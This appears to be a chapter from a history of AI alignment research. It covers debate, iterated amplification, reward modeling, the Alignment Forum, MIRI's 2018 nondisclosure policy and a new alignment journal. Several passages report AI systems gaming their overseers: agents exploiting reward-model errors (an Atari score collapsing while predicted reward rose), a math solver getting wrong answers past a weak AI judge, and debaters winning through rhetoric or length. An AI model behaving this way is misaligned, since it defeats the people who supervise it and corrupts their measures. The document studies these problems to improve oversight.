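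A debater can also win through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a strong first impression. This shifted verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it accused the real culprit or an innocent suspect. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge, so typical rhetoric may have less effect. However, agents trained to win debates would search for the tricks that work.

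### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed cooperation instead of competition. A person who can't answer a hard question may still be able to break it into easier ones and combine the answers. Copies of the AI agent answer the easier questions, and the agent then learns to do alone what the whole team did. Training consists of four processes that run at the same time:

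1. A person receives a question, asks copies of the agent several subquestions, and combines their replies into an answer. Software records each decision.
2. A second model learns to imitate the person's decisions.
3. This model takes the person's place and works with the agent to answer many more questions.
4. The agent learns to give the team's answers directly.

At first the agent's replies are random, so it can only learn answers that the person finds without help. Once it has learned those, the person can use its replies to answer slightly harder questions, and the agent then learns from the new answers. As this repeats, the person and agent together stay slightly more capable than the agent alone. Nobody has to supply correct answers or a reward function.

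Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy tasks. One was like tracking a card through repeated, identical shuffles of a 64-card deck. To find where a card is after 32 shuffles, you can ask where it is after 16, and then where a card in that position would be after 16 more. The other four were to work out the value of a variable defined through other variables, add up a function over all inputs matching a pattern, find the shortest distance between two points in a network, and find the root of the tree containing a given point.

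The agent learned all five tasks with at most a modest slowdown compared with ordinary training on correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. Ordinary training took tens of millions of labeled examples, while amplification took between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to break up a question, depending on the task.

In these experiments, a hand-coded algorithm that could always divide the question took the place of the person. The results therefore show that an agent can learn stably from a team that includes copies of itself, but, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledged, the experiments did not test whether people can divide up interesting real-world problems.

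### Dividing up human thought

Ought, a nonprofit led by Andreas Stuhlmüller, studied that missing part with human volunteers in place of AI. It called the idea factored cognition. In its 2018 design, a participant had perhaps 15 minutes to work on a question and could take notes and send subquestions to other participants. Nobody saw the whole problem, just as each copy of the agent in amplification sees only its own subquestion. Arithmetic is easy to divide this way, but a problem from the middle of a math textbook is much harder, because a reader would normally have spent weeks absorbing the earlier chapters.

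Stuhlmüller wrote that Ought's first experiments were small and that the participants already knew the research, so the results are weak evidence about anyone else. He planned longer experiments with paid contractors. The LessWrong page *Ought* lists a 2020 experiment by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans on solving math problems by relay. By 2022 Stuhlmüller was advocating a related idea, that people should supervise the process an AI system uses to reach its results.

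MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a deeper objection in March 2018, in response to essays by Christiano that the Alignment Forum later collected. He argued that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. He imagined a bureaucracy of decent people who each work for one day on a fragment of a problem. Together they might design something that none of them understands, much as the man in the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment produces fluent Chinese replies by following written rules, without knowing any Chinese. None of them could then tell whether the design was harmful, so their decency would have no effect on it. Yudkowsky also thought that imitating people closely enough to preserve their good intentions would take a very powerful AI, which developers would already need to trust.

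Christiano replied that he did not assume that good parts make a good whole. In his view, misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimization. He wanted to start with weak agents that were free of it, combine them without introducing it, and repeat. He agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said his approach would need other safeguards, including a way for a stronger overseer to detect hidden side effects of an agent's actions. He considered these safeguards hard, unsolved problems, and said that if they proved impossible, he would be largely convinced his approach was doomed.

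Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most about how far people can divide up intellectual work, and Christiano hoped to settle this with experiments on simple tasks. Language models have since made imitating human writing look much easier than Yudkowsky expected. That weakens his point about imitation but doesn't affect his point about the bureaucracy.

### Reward modeling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) built more directly on the comparison experiments. The reward model learns what to do, and the agent learns how to do it. Because the user only has to judge results, the agent can discover methods the user would never have thought of. Developers can also use a more capable agent with the same setup.

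Leike and colleagues assumed that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, since most people manage to learn what others want. They also assumed that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. The second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it, but they thought it would hold if the user also asked for an explanation.

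When a result is too hard to judge, the user gets help from agents trained earlier in the same way. Leike and colleagues called this recursive reward modeling. Suppose a user wants to train an agent to write fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take too long, so the user first trains assistants to summarize the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop. The user then relies on their reports to train the novelist, which could in turn help evaluate something harder. If the assistants overlook some aspect of the novel, the novelist may do anything with it, and small mistakes by early assistants might grow at each stage.

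They listed five main obstacles:

- People may not be able to provide enough feedback.
- The reward model may be wrong about situations it has not seen.
- The agent may exploit errors in the reward model.
- Some mistakes are unacceptable even once, such as a cooking robot using a poisonous ingredient.
- The agent may fail to learn good behavior even from a correct reward.

Researchers working on reward modeling thought its greatest weakness might be that agents exploit errors in the reward model. In one Atari experiment, researchers stopped updating a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent. The reward predicted by the model kept rising while the agent's real game score collapsed.

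The three proposals give the human judge different helpers. For example, a city might have to evaluate a design for a new transit system. In a debate, an opponent looks for the design's worst flaw and the judge decides whether the objection succeeds. In amplification, copies of the same agent estimate costs, delays and passenger numbers, and the judge combines the estimates. In recursive reward modeling, assistants trained with earlier feedback to review budgets or timetables report to the judge, who scores the design. Debate has an advantage when nobody knows which question to ask, because the opponent has a reason to find it. In the other two, the judge has to divide up the problem well or get help doing so.

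### Reward models and debate in current training

Non-recursive reward modeling became a standard part of chatbot training under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, with people comparing written responses instead of video clips. AI systems increasingly do the judging instead. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), developers rely on expert labels, AI ratings or both for work that software can't check, such as creative writing and the design of experiments.

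The obstacle that most worried Leike and colleagues remains. In chatbots, as Michael and colleagues pointed out, it means that a model can learn to sound truthful without being so. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) includes among its open research problems the need for better tests of reward models on tasks that people can't judge. Critiques written by models are a modest step toward recursive reward modeling. They have helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, though they sometimes describe problems that don't exist.

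In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate could protect a weak AI judge from exploitation. They trained a model to solve math problems and to criticize solutions, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the solver soon learned to get wrong answers past the judge, and its accuracy fell as its reward rose. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 percent, and accuracy then held steady. Training on the true answers gave 77.3 percent, so debate closed almost half the gap.

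The stability matters more than the two extra points, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training. But the stability depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

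Debate also doesn't help every AI judge. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. In three pairs, a critic raised a combined measure of the judge's accuracy on right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 points, and in the other two it made no difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarizing it. Nearly all the benefit came from the first critique, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. The PSPACE theorem depends on long exchanges, so it explains little of this gain.

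### AI as a judge of research

Leike and colleagues suggested that one agent could review research papers that another writes, because reviewing is easier than writing. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had reduced ten alignment failures in small models, but Anthropic had chosen failures that existing tests could measure. Much safety research has no such test, so someone has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing.

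In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well AI can judge research proposals. They asked experienced safety researchers to rate AI-written proposals, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. From the ratings given with strong confidence, they selected 92 pairs in which one proposal scored clearly higher. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the higher-scoring proposal 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another researcher and 50 percent for guessing.

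With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the ranking of models is unreliable. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the models did little reasoning and had no web search. More effort might improve both the researchers' and the models' judgments. The researchers' estimated agreement before discussion was only 53 percent, so developers may not have reliable human judgments to train on for some questions.

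## The Alignment Forum, the Alignment Newsletter and MIRI's nondisclosure policy

Researchers can only check and build on work they have seen. In 2018, people in AI safety disagreed about how much of their work to share, because a result that helps one person make AI safer may help another misuse it or make it more powerful.

In February, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) described how attackers could use AI to automate hacking, fly armed drones or fabricate convincing videos. Its 26 authors came from universities, OpenAI, think tanks, a computer security company and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. AI researchers usually publish their methods, so attackers can read them too. The report suggested that researchers in especially risky areas assess the dangers of a result before publishing it, and that the field explore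 ways of sharing some results only with trusted groups.

OpenAI took a similar view in its Charter, where it expected to publish less in general but share more of its safety research. That distinction works if people can tell safety research apart from other research, but MIRI came to doubt that they could.

### The Alignment Newsletter

At the start of 2018, anyone who wanted to follow alignment research had to check the blogs of several laboratories, academic preprints, and a handful of forums and personal websites. Rohin Shah, a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), began to do this for other people. He sent the first issue of the Alignment Newsletter to himself and one test reader on April 9, and a week later he had 141 subscribers.

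Each issue listed recent papers and posts by topic, with summaries of the main ones and Shah's opinions of them. Shah wanted each summary to be more useful than the paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion. He thought the opinions mattered most, because people who write papers tend to believe in their own ideas, and readers benefit from hearing from someone who didn't do the work. He also put every summary in a spreadsheet so that researchers could look up a paper or survey a topic.

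After a year the newsletter had 889 subscribers, several times the number of people who worked in the field. Shah had spent 700 to 800 hours on it, about half of which he would have spent reading and summarizing anyway. He couldn't tell how much researchers learned from it, because he received a comment on the content only about once every three or four weeks. He also saw a risk that if nearly everyone in a small field read the same opinion, many people might adopt it and then mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. He wasn't very worried, because each issue covered so much that few readers would remember any one idea.

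By September 2019 eight people were writing summaries for the newsletter and could choose to be paid, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019). The newsletter had more than 2,600 subscribers in May 2022, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter*. By then Shah worked at DeepMind and the newsletter no longer came out weekly. He titled the July 2022 issue, number 172, "Sorry for the long hiatus!", and the list of issues in Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* ends with number 173.

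### How the Alignment Forum worked

The newsletter helped people find research, but they had no common place to discuss it. MIRI had run a small site, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, since about 2015, mainly for its own kind of mathematical work. The programmers behind LessWrong, a public forum about reasoning and AI, built a replacement meant to serve the whole field. EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* dates the test version to July 10, 2018, and the official launch to October 29. MIRI helped with the project and let the new site import posts from the old forum.

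The developers wanted specialists to be able to talk without explaining the basics each time, and newcomers to have a way to get involved. They started with 50 to 100 members from MIRI, CHAI, OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI and similar groups, and planned to add others slowly. Only members could post directly on the Alignment Forum. Habryka explained in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that the site automatically copied everything members wrote to LessWrong, where anyone with an account could comment.

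Any Alignment Forum member could also promote a LessWrong post to the Forum, even if its author was a student with no contacts in the field. The author could then answer members' comments there. Users of both sites voted on posts, which gave each author a reputation score called karma. The developers kept a separate score for votes by Alignment Forum members, so a post that was popular with the general public did not automatically look important to specialists. If members often promoted an author's work and voted for it, the software would recommend that author to the moderators as a possible member.

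Before the launch, 34 people invited to the test version rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how often they wanted to see different kinds of posts. They gave 4.4 to new theoretical research, 4.2 to new machine learning research and 4.1 to informal discussion of research methods and assumptions, which an academic journal would rarely print. Forecasts of AGI got only 2.2. The developers had considered what a journal could offer, but thought a forum could provide faster and more thorough criticism.

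They opened with three series of introductory posts, called sequences, and released about one post a day. Paul Christiano's *Iterated Amplification* collected his essays on building capable systems out of weaker ones. Shah's *Value Learning* covered the difficulty of inferring people's preferences from their behavior. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI wrote the third, *Embedded Agency*.

### Embedded Agency

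A Go program is separate from the board it reasons about. The board is far simpler than the program, the rules never change, and no move can damage the computer running the program. Most mathematical theories of decision-making assume a similar separation between an agent and its surroundings. Demski and Garrabrant studied agents that are part of the world they reason about and much smaller than it. MIRI (2019) described their sequence as a new way to see MIRI's older research topics, as parts of one problem, which is that nobody knows how to characterize good reasoning for such agents.

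They divided the difficulty into four problems, which MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) defines briefly. An AI system might, for example, manage a data center, including the computers it runs on.

**Decision theory** is the study of how an agent should compare its options. The Go program works out what would follow from each move. The data center system could do the same before shutting down a row of machines, but it would also have to predict its own decisions. If it models itself well enough to predict that it will leave the machines on, it still needs a sensible way to work out what would happen if it turned them off.

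An **embedded world-model** is an agent's picture of a world that contains the agent. The system has to represent the entire building, itself included, using only some of the building's computers, so it must leave out most details. It also lacks the time to work out everything that follows from what it knows. Standard probability theory doesn't account for this limit, because it gives a mathematical statement a probability of 0 or 1 even if nobody has done the calculation.

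**Robust delegation** is the problem of handing a task to a more capable agent. An AI system might design a successor whose reasoning it cannot follow, and would need some reason to trust it. People face the same problem when they build the first system.

**Subsystem alignment** concerns parts of an agent that work against the whole. To save power, the system might search for a program that controls the cooling well, and find one that pursues a different goal that happened to coincide with good cooling during the search. In a real example, evolution favored people who passed on their genes, but the brains it produced want other things, and people invented birth control.

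MIRI hoped that solving these problems would let later developers see clearly what they had to solve, though it would not tell anyone how to build a safe AI system. The fourth problem soon had a wider influence. In 2019 MIRI intern Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others developed it in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which they released in installments on the Alignment Forum. The work could reach the rest of the field quickly because it was public.

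### What MIRI decided

On November 22, less than a month after the forum opened, MIRI announced that it would make its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Nate Soares (2018), its executive director, wrote that "most results discovered within MIRI will remain internal-only" unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. The policy covered results from all of MIRI's programs, though MIRI continued to publish some work, such as *Embedded Agency*.

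MIRI was most secretive about a set of projects it had begun in 2017. Modern AI systems learn through gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to a network's numbers, and the result is hard for people to interpret. MIRI was looking for a different foundation that would be transparent from the start. It wrote software to test its ideas, much of it in Haskell, but Soares did not expect the programs to classify pictures of cats anytime soon.

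Soares wanted the work to produce "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. He gave the example of infinity. If infinity plus 8 is still infinity, it seems you could subtract infinity from both sides and conclude that 8 equals 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 had no good answer to such puzzles, but a student today can learn one from the theory that Georg Cantor and others later worked out. Soares thought people were still as confused about words like "optimization" as they had been about infinity before Cantor.

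### The argument for secrecy

Soares's first reason for the policy was urgency. MIRI thought AGI was likely to cause a catastrophe and did not know how long it had. Most other people who worried about AGI already put effort into persuading or recruiting others, so he wanted MIRI to spend its time on research. Writing papers that outsiders could follow would slow the research down.

Soares also thought outsiders would gain little from ideas at this stage. He compared MIRI's current work to the hundreds of pages of notes in which the physicist Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed those discoveries into a few equations, and other scientists could wait for that shorter version. Soares added that people who had read MIRI's papers often badly misunderstood why it had written them.

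The next premise was that an insight about alignment might also make AI more powerful. Soares contrasted two kinds of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors by calculating with a lower and an upper limit. For example, the square root of 2 lies between 1.414 and 1.415. If you square both limits, the answer lies between 1.999396 and 2.002225, while ordinary arithmetic with 1.414 gives 1.999396 and no warning that it is slightly off. Interval arithmetic makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so a laboratory could not use it to build more powerful AI. If MIRI's discoveries were like that, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible.

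Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the way researchers discovered machine learning, even though it can't recognize a cat in a picture and a programmer can build a network that does so without thinking much about probability. Someone who published its first theorems could not have foreseen this. Soares argued that MIRI should wait to publish because it could not tell which kind of discovery it would make and might need years to find out. Waiting keeps both options open, since a laboratory can't make a published result secret again.

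He acknowledged that this premise depends on timing. If existing methods were already close to producing AGI, nobody would have time to turn MIRI's theories into new capabilities, so sharing them would pose little danger. MIRI's staff disagreed about how close AGI was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near.

Finally, Soares said that researchers think more freely in private. Some had noticed that they avoided whole lines of thought because they didn't yet know whether the results would be safe to share. They reported that their ideas ranged further at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion secret. This is weak evidence, since it consists of their own impressions and has no comparison with similar retreats where people could publish. MIRI itself noted in 2020 that small research retreats often produce unusually good conversations, partly because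 they are new and short.

The second and third premises are also in tension. If MIRI's notes were too confused to help other safety researchers, they would not have helped capabilities researchers much either. Soares could answer that far more people were working on capabilities, and that one of them might eventually develop a hint that nobody understood at first. But a safety researcher might do the same. The case for secrecy therefore depends mostly on how the two groups compare in size and skill, which he did not try to estimate.

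### Costs and objections

Soares expected the policy to have several drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit people and judge their abilities, because fewer candidates could try working with it first. It would get less outside criticism, and researchers elsewhere would lose the benefit of its discoveries. Donors would have less information to base decisions on, and keeping secrets would take effort. These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy earlier. By 2018 it had more money and cared less about outreach, so it thought it could accept them.

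A donor who compared AI safety charities every year pointed out that an institute might publish nothing because its work was dangerous, because it had failed, or because it had fooled itself into thinking that it had exciting secrets. Funding it on trust would reward anyone who claimed that their work was too dangerous to publish, while refusing would push researchers to reveal dangerous ideas for money. The donor suggested that large funders could read the secret work and vouch for it, but did not know of any that did.

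Outsiders could now learn little about MIRI's progress, even from its own grades. Early in 2018, Garrabrant predicted MIRI's progress on the four problems of embedded agency, on a scale from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). The published work fell short of his predictions on three of the four. For embedded world-models, he had predicted 3 and gave it 1. But MIRI had kept more of the year's research private than he expected, so it cautioned that the grades did not measure its overall progress. It made no public predictions for 2019.

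Researchers discussed the announcement on LessWrong, under Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018). A student planning a dissertation on related problems feared spending years rediscovering what MIRI already knew. Another reader said that people who might join MIRI in five years were probably learning the subject from its published work, and would read even rough notes if MIRI was confident the notes were safe. A third argued for several independent teams, since they are unlikely to all overlook the same fatal flaw. Secrecy keeps the teams independent but also prevents them from finding each other's mistakes.

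MIRI also had supporters there. David Manheim said that people who work on preventing biological attacks have the same difficulty, because discussing a danger in public may give someone the idea. Ben Pace, one of the Alignment Forum's developers, called the policy "a very bad strategy" for building the field, but found it sensible for an institute that cared only about research progress.

### The outcome at MIRI

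The secret projects did not succeed. At the end of 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the effort to find new foundations had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left.

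MIRI's secret research did not fail for lack of money. MIRI spent about $3.75 million in 2018 and expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, when Open Philanthropy alone gave it $4.38 million. A few large funders were evidently willing to trust it. The effect of secrecy on the research is harder to assess. Outside criticism might have exposed a flaw in the theory sooner, or the problem might have been too hard for anyone. Because the work stayed secret, other researchers could not find out which, and had little chance to learn from the failure.

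The research MIRI published has lasted better. A MIRI employee, giving a personal view in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), called the older work on the foundations of agency a clear success whose ideas had become basic to discussions of the subject. The employee said an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". The comparison doesn't show whether openness made the difference, because the projects had different aims and nobody can cite a secret result. In the same discussion, a potential donor asked for a list of what MIRI had produced and what it had cost, much as donors had in 2018. The employee replied that MIRI mainly sought donors comfortable funding varied, speculative projects without a detailed justification for each.

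By then MIRI had reversed its view of outreach. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024), its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. After the release of ChatGPT, the public and politicians had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI expected, so in 2023 it had begun working toward an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. Research became a lower priority than policy and communication. One staff member dissented in a footnote, arguing that MIRI was better at research and should use it to support regulation.

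In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI (2025) reported that about seven people worked on communication and that another team was drafting the terms of an international agreement. The institute still supported a small amount of technical alignment research. In 2018 MIRI had wanted to avoid explaining its work, but it now spent much of its budget explaining the danger of AI, rather than a method for making it safe.

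### A journal for alignment research

Most alignment research in 2026 is public. Researchers post preprints, submit papers to machine learning conferences, and discuss their work on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong. When the founders of a new journal, the Alignment Journal, first announced it, they argued that conferences serve theoretical work badly, partly because they lack suitable reviewers and favor papers that improve scores on standard tests. Forums are quick, but nobody certifies the quality of a post, and readers favor fashionable topics. In 2018 the Alignment Forum's developers had hoped that open discussion would do the job of peer review.

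The journal plans to pay its reviewers. Reviewers will also write a short guide to each accepted paper, explaining whom it is for, what it contributes and where readers should be careful. According to *An Alignment Journal*, reviewers stay anonymous while they assess a paper, but the journal will normally publish their names if it accepts the paper.

By September 2026 the editors had begun to invite papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. *The Alignment Journal* (2026) lists Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, two of the researchers who proposed debate, among its advisers. One of its senior editors, Vanessa Kosoy, did some of the mathematical work that MIRI chose to publish in 2020. The editors require every submission to be available as a public preprint, which rules out research that its authors want to keep secret. They also want negative results, including failed attempts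 at a mathematical theory, if the authors can explain why they failed. MIRI's 2020 account of its abandoned projects gave three possible reasons, but too little detail for anyone else to choose between them.
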